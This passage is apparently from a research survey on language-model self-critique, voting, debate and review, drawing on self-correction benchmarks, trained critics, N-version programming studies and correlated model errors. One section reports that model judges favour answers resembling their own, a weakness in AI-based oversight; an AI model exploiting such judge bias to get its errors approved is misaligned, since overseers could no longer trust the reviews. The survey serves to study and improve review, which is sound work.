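The answer key in these experiments served as a perfect outside check. Real checks are less complete, but several groups found that they also help. In CRITIC, a method Gou and colleagues published in 2023, the model uses tools such as search engines and calculators while reviewing its answer. Huang and colleagues cite CRITIC as evidence that models verify and correct their answers better with tools, and note that its gains shrink considerably without them. They also cite experiments in which models successfully debugged programs after seeing the results of running the code.

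Planning problems are especially well suited to testing self-critique, because a program can check whether every move in a plan is legal and whether the plan reaches its goal. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati compared this kind of checking with self-critique on planning problems and puzzles. A sound external verifier, one that never accepts an invalid solution, improved the results, but the model's own critique did not.

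A sound verifier can help in two ways, and the overall score doesn't separate them. Its feedback may help the model fix a mistake, or it may only reject wrong answers until the model produces a correct one. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a certain kind of puzzle on each independent attempt. If the verifier returns only "wrong" and the model starts afresh each time, the model will find a valid solution within five attempts 83% of the time, with no information about what its mistakes were. To find out whether the content of a critique matters, an experimenter has to compare it with a bare rejection over the same number of attempts.

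### The self-correction blind spot

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it doesn't know enough to recognise it, or because it doesn't use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to separate these explanations by testing models on the same error in two places. In the external condition, the error appears in the user's message. In the internal condition, it appears at the start of the model's own reply, as if the model had written it, and the model continues from there.

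Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an internal error) / (accuracy after an external error)

A model that corrects its own errors as often as the user's scores zero, and one that corrects only the user's scores 100%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. This is the relative drop in correction rate when the error is in the model's own reply, not the share of errors that the models miss. On altered GSM8K solutions, the models reached the right answer 88.1% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 18.3% when it was in their own reply. On trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 with the wrong answer 3, the averages were 91.0% and 49.9%.

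Unlike a self-critique loop, the experiment's internal condition never asks the model to check anything. In same-session review, the request for a review starts a new turn, so the model is no longer in the middle of writing the draft. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the role an error belongs to from its position in the conversation, and so makes no claim about authorship. The blind spot helps explain why models continue past their own mistakes while drafting, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when a user asks them to look again.

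Most of the errors were planted, which keeps the two conditions comparable but may make the errors easier to recognise than a model's natural mistakes. Tsui therefore collected wrong answers that three small models (7 or 8 billion parameters each) had produced on other benchmarks, and showed each model its own errors as if the user had made them. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors, depending on the model and the benchmark. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. It also suggests that, in a loop built on such models, moving the draft into a new conversation would leave roughly nine in ten of their errors in place, at least without further prompting.

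When the models have the knowledge to correct an error, a small prompt is enough to make them use it. Appending the word "Wait" after the internal error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui traces the effect to training data. Ordinary collections of example answers contain almost no passages in which a writer makes a mistake, notices it and goes back, whereas collections written by reasoning models contain many. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from such a collection reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Its accuracy after internal errors on the GSM8K items rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. However, part of the reduction came from a drop in accuracy after external errors, from 65.2% to 55.6%, because the blind spot is measured relative to that accuracy.

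Tsui also altered the same model's internal activity. The difference between its activity in the two conditions gives a direction that represents whose turn contains the error. Pushing the activity along that direction, towards its state when the error is in the user's turn, raised recovery from internal errors on the GSM8K items from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, with the text unchanged. A push of the same size in a random direction had almost no effect.

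### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, show little or no blind spot, and some recover slightly better from internal errors than from external ones. The clearest comparison in Tsui's data comes from Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without its reasoning mode. After internal errors, it reached the right answer 4.5% of the time without reasoning and 89.4% with it. Appending "Wait" with reasoning off raised the rate to 79.3%.

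This limits how far the results of 2023 apply today. Huang and colleagues tested models that did little checking between their first and second answers. A reasoning model may go through several cycles of doubt and revision before anyone sees a draft, so its users may gain from self-correction without running a separate loop. But the model has already searched that draft for errors, so a further pass may find fewer of those that remain. The blind-spot experiment doesn't test such a further pass.

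Evidence on commercial frontier models is limited, partly because most of them don't let an experimenter write the start of the model's reply. Tsui was able to test two. The average blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 99.7% of external errors but only 42.7% of internal ones. That model dates from May 2025, and current models may score differently, particularly when they reason before answering.

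### Training models to criticise and revise

If models lack practice at correcting themselves, training might provide it. SCoRe, an early method for this (Kumar et al., 2024), trains a model to get better at revising its own answers without outside feedback. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward.

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate critic. A generator answers a problem, the critic judges the answer and comments on it, and the generator tries again. Both start from the same base model, but reinforcement learning updates only the critic.

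The obvious way to reward a critic is by whether the revised answer is right. Xi and colleagues found that this produces overly cautious critics, which mostly encouraged the generator to leave its answer alone. The generator then changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, but it corrected hardly any more wrong answers. When critics received an extra reward for corrections, the generator corrected more wrong answers but continued to change right ones to wrong ones. In both cases, critics got better at judging one kind of answer and worse at judging the other. Xi and colleagues therefore trained the critic in two stages, first rewarding only correct verdicts, then also rewarding successful revisions.

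The results for Qwen2.5-7B show what the two stages added. MATH contains competition problems, and AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra questions. The middle column gives results for a critic trained only on example critiques.

| Accuracy (%) | No critic | Critic trained on examples | Two-stage critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, final answers | 45.7 | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| GSM8K, final answers | 75.7 | 78.8 | 87.7 |
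| AQuA, final answers | 63.4 | 59.5 | 65.8 |
| MATH, critic's verdicts | – | 67.6 | 85.2 |
| GSM8K, critic's verdicts | – | 79.4 | 90.4 |
| AQuA, critic's verdicts | – | 68.7 | 78.1 |

The verdict scores of the critic in the middle column, which learned from examples, are less impressive than they look. Approving every GSM8K answer would be right 75.7% of the time, and this critic scored less than 4 points higher. On AQuA, it lowered the accuracy of the final answers. On all three benchmarks, the two-stage critic did much better than blanket approval, and final accuracy rose.

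Training on these benchmarks helped with similar problems more than with harder ones. The critic hadn't trained on SVAMP, another set of simple word problems, but accuracy there rose from 80.3% to 89.7%. On TheoremQA, where problems require applying theorems, it rose from 19.4% to 21.4%. The experiments trained only the critic, using thousands of graded answers, so they don't show whether giving the generator the same training would have improved its first answers by as much.

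Most of this evidence comes from small models. Xi and colleagues worked mainly with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, which got about a quarter to a third of school arithmetic problems wrong. The break-even formula implies that a critic that helps such a model could make a much more accurate model worse.

### Critique against voting and debate

A critique loop calls a model several times, so a fair comparison should allow the alternative several calls too. The simplest alternative is self-consistency, which asks for several independent answers and takes the most common one, without any critique.

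Huang and colleagues compared voting with debate, in which several copies of a model see each other's answers and revise their own. They reused an earlier team's prompts with three copies of GPT-3.5, but tested all 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set instead of the 100 the earlier team had used. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

| Answers generated | Majority vote | Debate among three copies |
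|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

The first row isolates most of the effect of voting, since three copies that vote without debating score 5.8 points higher than a single answer. A round of debate adds 0.7 points, while using the same three extra answers as votes adds 2.8. A second round of debate adds nothing. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate worked here as an indirect way of voting.

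Tayal and colleagues' 2026 survey similarly finds that current debate methods don't consistently beat simpler single-agent methods. They argue that debate helps only when the participants are really different, since models with the same biases tend to produce a redundant consensus. This is the covariance problem from the theory of separate reviewers. Similarity is the only source of shared errors among voters who never see each other's answers, but debaters can also persuade each other of wrong answers.

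Two later papers favour critique over voting, though their evidence differs in strength. Xi and colleagues found that, on MATH, a vote over *K* complete cycles of answer, critique and revision was more accurate than a vote over 3*K* plain answers, which takes the same number of calls. The comparison doesn't count the training of the critic, and critique and revision calls take somewhat more computation than plain answers because their prompts are longer. Still, the result is evidence that an accurate, trained critic can improve accuracy more than extra votes.

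Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, used no trained critic. A model writes eight solutions, revises each in four rounds of rewriting, critique and correction, and then votes over the eight results. With this method, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, scored 58.0% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 29.4% for a vote over eight plain solutions. But the full procedure makes 104 model calls, while the plain vote makes 8. Bilal and colleagues state that their main comparison holds the number of solutions equal, not the computation, and that they didn't test a larger plain vote that used as much computation as the full procedure.

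They do give a reason to doubt that more votes would close the gap. On a set of difficult competition problems, going from 2 to 32 solutions raised the number of distinct lines of reasoning only from about 1.2 to 2.5. Extra votes also only make it more certain which answer the model gives most often, so they won't correct that answer if it is wrong. Revision can change which answer is most common.

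It is less clear that criticism produced the improvement. Bilal and colleagues also ran the procedure without the critique step, so the model rewrote and corrected its solutions without any comments on them. The small model still scored 55.6%. The critique accounted for at most 2.4 of the 28.6 points that the full procedure gained over plain voting. The rest came from rewriting, perhaps because a weak model often leaves a first solution unfinished. For a stronger 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, plain voting scored 79.0%, rewriting without critique 80.4%, and the full procedure 81.6%.

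These comparisons suggest that when a problem has a short, definite answer and the number of model calls is limited, voting is a safe method to try first. Gains from a critique loop can be attributed to the critique only if the loop outperforms both a vote that uses the same number of calls and a loop that rewrites without critique.

### Engineering work without an answer key

Voting works on arithmetic because correct solutions end in the same number. Correct payment functions may have entirely different code, and sound bridge designs may look nothing alike. To vote on programs, someone first has to run them on the same inputs and group those that behave alike, which requires a good set of inputs. The method that most often matches or beats critique on known-answer problems is therefore unavailable for much engineering work, or requires an outside check that would be useful on its own.

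The break-even formula also works poorly for large projects because it scores each one as either entirely correct or wrong. If each of a project's 100 functions independently has a 5% chance of a defect, the project has a 0.6% chance of being free of defects. Almost every project is then already wrong before revision, so a revision that removes one defect and adds three would usually count as harmless. For large projects, researchers have to count the defects that each pass removes and adds.

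The Constrained Generation task, which gives the model a long list of concepts to include, is the closest of these experiments to working from a specification. Repeated passes helped on this task. Madaan and colleagues report that average coverage across three models rose from 29.0% to 40.3%, 46.7% and then 49.7% over three rounds. Checking a list for missing items is easier than judging a chain of reasoning, and engineering reviews include many such checks, such as confirming that every input has a limit and every error has a handler. The experiment by Huang and colleagues shows that much of this gain can come from stating the list clearly at the start, but real requirements are often too long for a generator to satisfy them all in one attempt.

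Arithmetic problems also include all the information needed to solve them, whereas the payment function's requirements were incomplete. Doing well on GSM8K shows that a critic can follow reasoning from given premises, but not that it would notice a missing premise.

In other respects, the experiments may understate how well self-correction works in engineering. Huang and colleagues withheld outside feedback, while a programmer can usually compile the code and run it. They also had the model answer again after every review, so a mistaken criticism could lead it to replace a right answer with a wrong one. An engineering team can instead leave the code alone until someone produces an input that makes it fail.

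## How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers can estimate how common shared blind spots are, before testing any critic, by giving several programmers or models the same task and recording whether they go wrong in the same places. They first did this with people in the 1980s, and two groups did it with language models in 2026.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities write the same program without discussing it. The program, part of a simple anti-missile system, checked radar points against 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and then determined whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. The tests were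 different for each program because a common set might have filtered the same faults out of all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million random inputs and compared its 241 results per input with those of a carefully checked reference program.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. To calculate how many joint failures to expect by chance, Knight and Leveson took each program's own failure rate and assumed independence, so that

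P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

Less reliable programs are therefore expected to share more failures by chance. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post, puts the expected number of shared failures at 127, about a tenth of the observed number.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. In one case, four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but with the limited precision that the specification required, it gave wrong results in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson attributed the shared faults to gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment. The same faults also appeared in programs from both universities, so common teaching doesn't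 explain them.

### Does voting need independence?

The result cast doubt on N-version programming, the voting scheme that Eckhardt and Lee had analysed. Its leading advocate, Algirdas Avizienis, and three of his former students objected that the programmers had worked too casually, the testing was inadequate and the problem was too small. They also said that their own experiments had found few identical faults.

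In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. They also pointed out that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because two different faults can cause failures on the same input if both affect the calculation it requires. A NASA-led experiment on 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, had since rejected independence as well. The use of students is a fair criticism, but it applied equally to the critics' experiments.

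Les Hatton made a different case for the technique in 1997. He accepted that versions fail together, but argued that three programs of ordinary quality, combined by a vote, could still be more reliable than one excellent program built with the same effort. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, checked this against existing data. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average program failed on 698 inputs in a million and the average trio on 37, which is 19 times better. (Independent programs with the same failure rates would have done more than 600 times better.)

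Hatton's argument also requires voting to help at least as much when the programs improve, but Littlewood and colleagues found conflicting evidence. Removing the worst of the students' programs eventually made voting more valuable. In the NASA data, though, voting cut failures by a factor of 64 under a condition where single programs failed about 6 times in 1,000, and by a factor of only 2 where they failed about 4 times in 100,000. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that the benefit has to be measured in each case.

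### The same specification, given to coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with language models in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to 23 models, run through five coding agents (systems in which a model writes, runs and corrects code), and asked each model for one version in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

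| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 698 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of a three-program vote | 37 | 131 |

The agents' programs were individually more reliable, but voting helped them much less. Small differences between the columns mean little because the two sets of inputs weren't the same, but the gap between a 19-fold improvement and a 3-fold one is large.

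The reason seems to be one very common mistake. Of the 48 programs, 21 failed at least once, and these 21 form 210 pairs. In 121 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. That number is possible only if 16 of the 21 programs all had identical failures. This group includes programs written in different languages and by different agents. In 87 of the 121 matching pairs, the two programs came from different agents.

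Ron and colleagues inspected the code and found that many programs calculated the wrong circle. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, a program must find the smallest circle that contains them. These programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger, so the program wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

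A vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share. About a quarter of all possible trios contain at least two programs from the group of 16, and the worst trios failed on 419 inputs. Much of the average gain came from outvoting one very bad program whenever the other two were right. That program failed 10,469 times and accounts for 218 of the 387 failures in the single-program average. Even so, 68% of trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs, so a weaker version of Hatton's point still holds.

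The experiment covers one specification, with one program from each combination of agent, model and language. The specification has been public for decades, so the models may have seen it, or solutions to it, in training.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

A second study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), covers many more tasks. The researchers gave twelve models 224 programming-contest problems. Each model wrote five solutions in each of five languages under each of three prompts: a plain request, one to reason step by step, and one for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests and ran the rest on ten ordinary tests and about twenty edge cases per problem, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size.

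They corrected for accuracy separately for each pair of programs. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, they would share F₁F₂/T failures on average by chance. The score is the observed overlap minus this expected overlap, divided by the standard deviation of the overlap under chance. A score of zero means the programs share as many failures as they would if they failed independently. If two programs each fail two of ten tests, the expected overlap is 0.4, and they score 3.0 if both fail the same two.

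The average was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. About 66% of pairs overlapped significantly more than chance on ordinary tests, and 72% on edge cases.

Code that looked different failed somewhat differently, but the failures were still far from independent. C++ programs by the same model had an average similarity of 0.76, where 1 means identical, and programs by different models averaged 0.55. Programs by the same model also shared more failures than programs by different models, particularly on edge cases. The three prompts made almost no difference to either measure, so asking one model for an unconventional approach is a poor substitute for asking another model, at least when writing code.

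Voting among three programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.90, and voting among five raised it to 0.91. Nogueira and colleagues also calculated how much voting would have raised reliability if the same programs had failed independently.

| Share of the possible gain achieved | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 43% | 44% |
| All from the same model | 27% | 24% |
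| At least two different models | 44% | 44% |

Choosing a better model could matter more than voting. The best pair of models reached 0.97, while the strongest model, GPT-OSS, reached 0.98 on its own.

The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs to see why they failed. On one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, yet most had the same fault of judging a grid by totals such as its dimensions and ignoring how its values were arranged. Counting shared test failures can therefore miss shared causes. Programs with different faults can also fail the same tests, which a count of identical faults would miss.

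### Choosing the same wrong answer

Programs can fail on the same input in different ways. Multiple-choice questions allow a stricter test of whether two models make the same mistake, because we can check whether they choose the same wrong option. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this with existing results from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and the other 71. They counted only questions that both models got wrong, so agreement on right answers doesn't make two accurate models appear similar.

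On Helm, the smaller leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Kim and colleagues used regression to find which pairs of models agree most. Sharing a developer added about 2 percentage points to agreement on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, and sharing a base architecture added 8 on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on Helm. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts 74% agreement instead of 60%, even if they have different developers.

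Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that also uses right answers and the probability a model gives to each option. Their measure, CAPA, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. Two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions should agree on about 81% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, they score 0.46. Two models that are each right half the time should agree on only 33%, so the same 90% agreement gives them 0.85. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

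This seems to contradict Nogueira and colleagues, who found that stronger models' failures were less typical. The tasks may explain the difference. On the programming problems, weaker models often made the same elementary mistakes, such as choosing a method too slow for large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 solutions with one such fault, and the strongest models avoided it. On multiple-choice questions, strong models may mostly miss those with one very tempting wrong option. Accurate models will also agree on an answer that counts as an error if the answer key is wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to correct than others. Neither result is enough to conclude that two frontier models make a better or worse pair of reviewers than two older ones.

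### Why models share mistakes

Shared errors can come from similar training data, similar architecture, an ambiguous specification, or a task that is hard for almost anyone. Eckhardt and Lee showed that uneven difficulty alone can produce joint failures, so counting those failures isn't enough to identify their cause.

The students' experiment is good evidence that difficulty matters, since its programmers had not all learned from the same collection of text. To measure how much difficulty contributes to shared failures among models, a researcher could estimate the difficulty of each item from a large group of other models, then check whether two models fail together more often than those estimates predict. The calculations in both N-version studies instead treat every test as equally hard. Nogueira and colleagues partly allow for this by scoring edge cases separately, but tests within each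 group still differ in difficulty.

Researchers could test whether an ambiguous specification causes shared mistakes by clarifying the disputed passage and requesting new programs, or by giving some programmers a specification written by someone else. Shape of Code reports no known published study that measures how much a single shared specification contributes to these mistakes. One early experiment used specifications in three languages, but the same person wrote all three, so they could share a misunderstanding. Ambiguity probably explains little of the overlap in Nogueira and colleagues' study, because contest problems have precise statements and one correct result. Ron and colleagues found an ambiguous rule about angles. They say in their summary that most errors trace back to weaknesses in the specification, but when they inspected the errors, they attributed the largest group to bad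 geometry.

Developer and architecture are easier to study because some pairs of models share them and others don't. Kim and colleagues' regression compares such pairs on the same questions, so questions that are hard for every model can't alone explain the extra agreement between models from the same company. But that extra agreement is small compared with the agreement among models in general, and the regression can't separate how much of the general agreement comes from overlapping training text and how much from questions with tempting wrong answers. A company's models also tend to share both training data and architecture. Separating the effects of the two would require training one architecture on different data and different architectures on the same data, which none of these studies did.

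In a critique loop, a critic from another company may therefore catch errors specific to models from the generator's developer, but it is less likely to help with a confusing requirement or with geometry that most models get wrong.

### Favouritism and ignorance

A critic can also approve a wrong answer because the answer resembles its own output. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models used as evaluators recognise and favour their own output. A common precaution is to exclude the judge from the models it scores.

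Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose multiple-choice answers resembled their own. For every judge, similarity and marks were still correlated after controlling for the accuracy of the model being marked, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

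Goel and colleagues call this "affinity bias", by analogy with interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. But a judge with no such preference could produce the same result. If the judge would itself give a particular wrong answer, it will mark that answer correct whichever model gives it, and models similar to the judge will give it more often.

Kim and colleagues tested models as judges by using one model's multiple-choice answers as the answer key for marking every other model. The marking compared only answers, so the judge couldn't favour a model by recognising its writing. It still overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same company, because wrong answers that matched its own counted as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were wrong.

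An experimenter can tell favouritism from ignorance by first asking the critic to answer the question in a new session, then showing it the wrong draft. If the critic answered correctly but still approves the draft, ignorance doesn't explain the approval. The cause could be favouritism or a tendency to accept any draft. Showing the critic the same wrong answer in its own wording and in another model's would help to separate the two. Remedies include hiding who wrote the draft, rewriting it in neutral language, or having the critic work out its own answer before it reads the draft.

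None of these will help much if the critic gives the same wrong answer in the new session. A model that thinks the smallest circle around three points always passes through all of them will approve a program that makes the same mistake, no matter who is named as the author. Catching the error requires a geometry reference, a critic that doesn't share the misconception, or a test with three points in a nearly straight line.

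## Experiments that vary the reviewer, the context and the number of rounds

Models that tend to make the same mistakes may still catch some of them on review. To measure how many, a researcher can give several reviewers the same drafts, with errors in known places, and change one feature of the review at a time. Song tried this in three 2026 preprints, all using the same set of drafts. Other groups have tested adversarial instructions, but two of these groups had no ground truth and used language models to score the results.

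### Fresh context against the original session

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Song's drafts in Korean. They were ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the same model planted five errors in each draft: a false fact, an internal contradiction, a problem in the intended environment, something a reader could misunderstand, and an omission. For example, it changed a comparison in a function that counts business days so that Saturday counted as a working day. In a tutorial on login tokens, it used the same key to sign two kinds of token.

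A program matched each reviewer's findings to the 150 planted errors. Song scored each review by its F1, which combines precision and recall, and averaged the scores.

The first study compared four ways for Claude to review the drafts. It could review in the session that produced the draft, review there a second time, start a new session with the draft and the original request, or start a new session with the draft alone. The first version of the paper reported that the last of these, fresh-context review, beat same-session review by about four points of F1 (p = 0.008). But that test used only the first of three runs, and Song later published the other two:

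| F1 (%) | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, draft only | 37.2 | 25.0 | 23.7 |
| Same session | 25.7 | 28.6 | 19.4 (excluded) |
| New session, draft and request | 23.8 | 20.8 | 26.9 |
| Same session, second review | 18.7 | 22.5 | 23.9 |

Song excluded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not have been a model's unedited output. Without that run, fresh-context review averages 28.6% and same-session review 27.1%, a difference that is not significant (p = 0.26). Including the run makes the difference significant (p = 0.043), so the original conclusion depends on records that Song cannot verify.

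Even a larger gap would have been hard to interpret, because the fresh-context reviewer lacked the original request as well as the conversation, and it often wrote in English while the same-session reviewer wrote in Korean. Starting a new session also made little visible difference to which errors Claude found. On average, a fresh-context and a same-session review shared 59.9% of their matched errors (errors found by both, divided by errors found by either), compared with 52.2% for two fresh-context reviews.

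The second review in the same session did score significantly lower than fresh-context review, averaging 21.7%. Song concludes that anyone who wants a second review should get it in a new session. But the wording of the request may explain part of the result. Claude was told that something may have been missed and asked to focus on parts it hadn't pointed out before. A reviewer that follows this instruction will repeat fewer of its earlier findings, which lowers the second review's score even if the two reviews together find more.

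### Extra rounds

*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, March 2026) tested whether a second round improves fresh-context review. After the first review, the reviewer wrote questions about the draft. A new session then reviewed the draft with either those questions alone or the questions and an author's answers. In a third variant, the second reviewer saw only the draft. Song counted the findings of both rounds together.

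| Average per draft | One review | Second round with questions | Second round with questions and answers | Two separate reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found, out of 5 | 2.64 | 2.96 | 3.03 | 3.10 |
| False findings | 5.23 | 9.17 | 8.47 | 9.70 |
| Repeated findings of the same error | 1.43 | 3.27 | 3.70 | 5.60 |
| Recall | 53% | 59% | 61% | 62% |
| Precision | 30% | 20% | 20% | 17% |
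| F1 | 0.376 | 0.293 | 0.303 | 0.263 |

(Song had improved the matching program for Korean text, so these scores aren't comparable with those of the first study.)

False findings grew much faster than real ones. The single review produced about two false findings for every planted error it found. With questions and answers, the second round found another 0.37 planted errors per draft and produced another 3.24 false findings, or about nine for each real one. Song attributes this to pressure on the reviewer to report something new once it has found the easy errors.

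Part of the drop in F1 comes from Song's precision calculation, which counts a second report of the same planted error against the reviewer. Two separate reviews will repeat each other, and a user could merge the repeats. Without that penalty, the averages in the table give an F1 of about 0.41 for one review, 0.37 for the variant with answers and 0.35 for the other two. One review still scores best, but its lead over two separate reviews shrinks from 0.11 to 0.06.

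Song concludes that one round is optimal. This is true if F1 is the goal, but all the second rounds found additional errors. Whether finding another 0.4 errors per draft is worth sorting through three or four more false findings depends on how serious the missed errors would be. A second round would probably be worthwhile for a payment function but not for a presentation script.

The results of the two separate reviews also resemble the case in the theory where some defects are nearly undetectable. The first review found 53% of the planted errors. If every error had been equally easy to find, the second would have found about 53% of the rest, but it found only 18%. Song ran this variant only once, so the figure is rough.

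Giving the second reviewer more to read caused another problem, which Song calls "review target drift". In a pilot, the prompt also asked the reviewer to check the author's answers, and it began to criticise the answers instead of the draft. In one case, three of its four new findings were about the conversation. A revised prompt told the reviewer to treat the answers as reference only, but false findings fell only from 11.4 to 10.5 per draft.

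Song suggests spending extra computation on parallel reviews and keeping only findings that at least two of three reviewers report. This vote reached an F1 of 0.393. In Song's test it clearly beat the two-round variant with answers, but its F1 was only 0.017 higher than that of a single review.

In these experiments, the critic reread unchanged drafts in each round. A loop that repairs the draft after each round could behave differently, because repairs remove errors that would otherwise attract the critic's attention and can introduce new ones.

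### Review by a different model

The October study added reviewers from other companies. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each reviewed all 30 drafts three times with the original request and three times without it. With the four earlier kinds of Claude review, the study had ten conditions and 900 sessions. Song excluded the 30 doubtful sessions and 14 that had failed, which left 856.

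| Reviewer | Saw the request | F1 (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 32.3 | 28.6 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 32.1 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 29.0 | 29.2 | 29.3 |
| Claude, new session | No | 28.6 | 31.5 | 27.1 |
| Claude, same session | Yes | 27.1 | 26.2 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 27.0 | 34.2 | 23.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 26.8 | 30.6 | 24.9 |
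| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 24.0 | 35.1 | 20.0 |
| Claude, new session | Yes | 23.8 | 27.4 | 21.8 |
| Claude, same session, second review | Yes | 21.7 | 21.0 | 22.7 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only the bottom row differs significantly from Claude's fresh-context review. GPT-5.4 scored highest, but its lead over fresh-context Claude could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest outside model, did no better than Claude reviewing in its own session, so using a different model was evidently not enough to get a good review.

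The clearer result is that a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together matched more errors than two Claude reviews. In the first run, Claude's fresh-context review matched 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4's matched 64, with 35 in common, so together they matched 85 (56.7%). Two fresh-context reviews by Claude matched 64 (42.7%). The difference of 14 percentage points is statistically significant (p = 0.006, 95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0).

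But GPT-5.4 alone matched as many errors in one review as Claude did in two. The mixed pair may therefore have done better because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, rather than because the two models differed. To test this, Song compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 drafts where every session succeeded, the mixed pair matched 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76. That gain of 4.1 points is not significant (p = 0.184), and the data are consistent with anything from a small loss to a gain of 10 points. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only from 85 errors to 87.

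The joint misses also show how far the two models were from independent. Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed

(94/150) × (86/150) = 35.9%

of the errors, or about 54. They both missed 65, or 43.3%. In the terms of Littlewood and Miller's theory, the covariance between their miss rates was positive, at about 7 percentage points, so the pair lacked the complementary difficulties that let two methods beat independence.

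The same calculation for the two Claude reviews gives an excess of 7 or 10 points, depending on which of Claude's other two runs supplied the second review. By this measure, GPT-5.4's review was at best slightly more independent of Claude's review than another Claude review was. Most of the mixed pair's advantage came from GPT-5.4's higher recall. Song found that reviews by different models shared a smaller percentage of matched errors (37% to 46%) than reviews by the same model (52% to 62%), but notes that unequal detection rates can also lower the overlap.

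The averages also hide a difference between kinds of work:

| F1 (%) | Claude, new session, no request | GPT-5.4 with request | GPT-5.4 without request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 40.7 | 37.2 | 29.8 |
| Documents | 24.5 | 42.1 | 40.7 |
| Presentation scripts | 20.7 | 15.4 | 25.8 |

On documents, every outside reviewer scored higher than every kind of Claude review. On code, fresh-context Claude scored highest because it raised fewer false alarms, although GPT-5.4 with the request found slightly more of the planted errors (40.0% against 36.7%). Each row covers only ten drafts, and Song didn't test the differences for significance, so they are weak grounds for choosing a reviewer by type of work.

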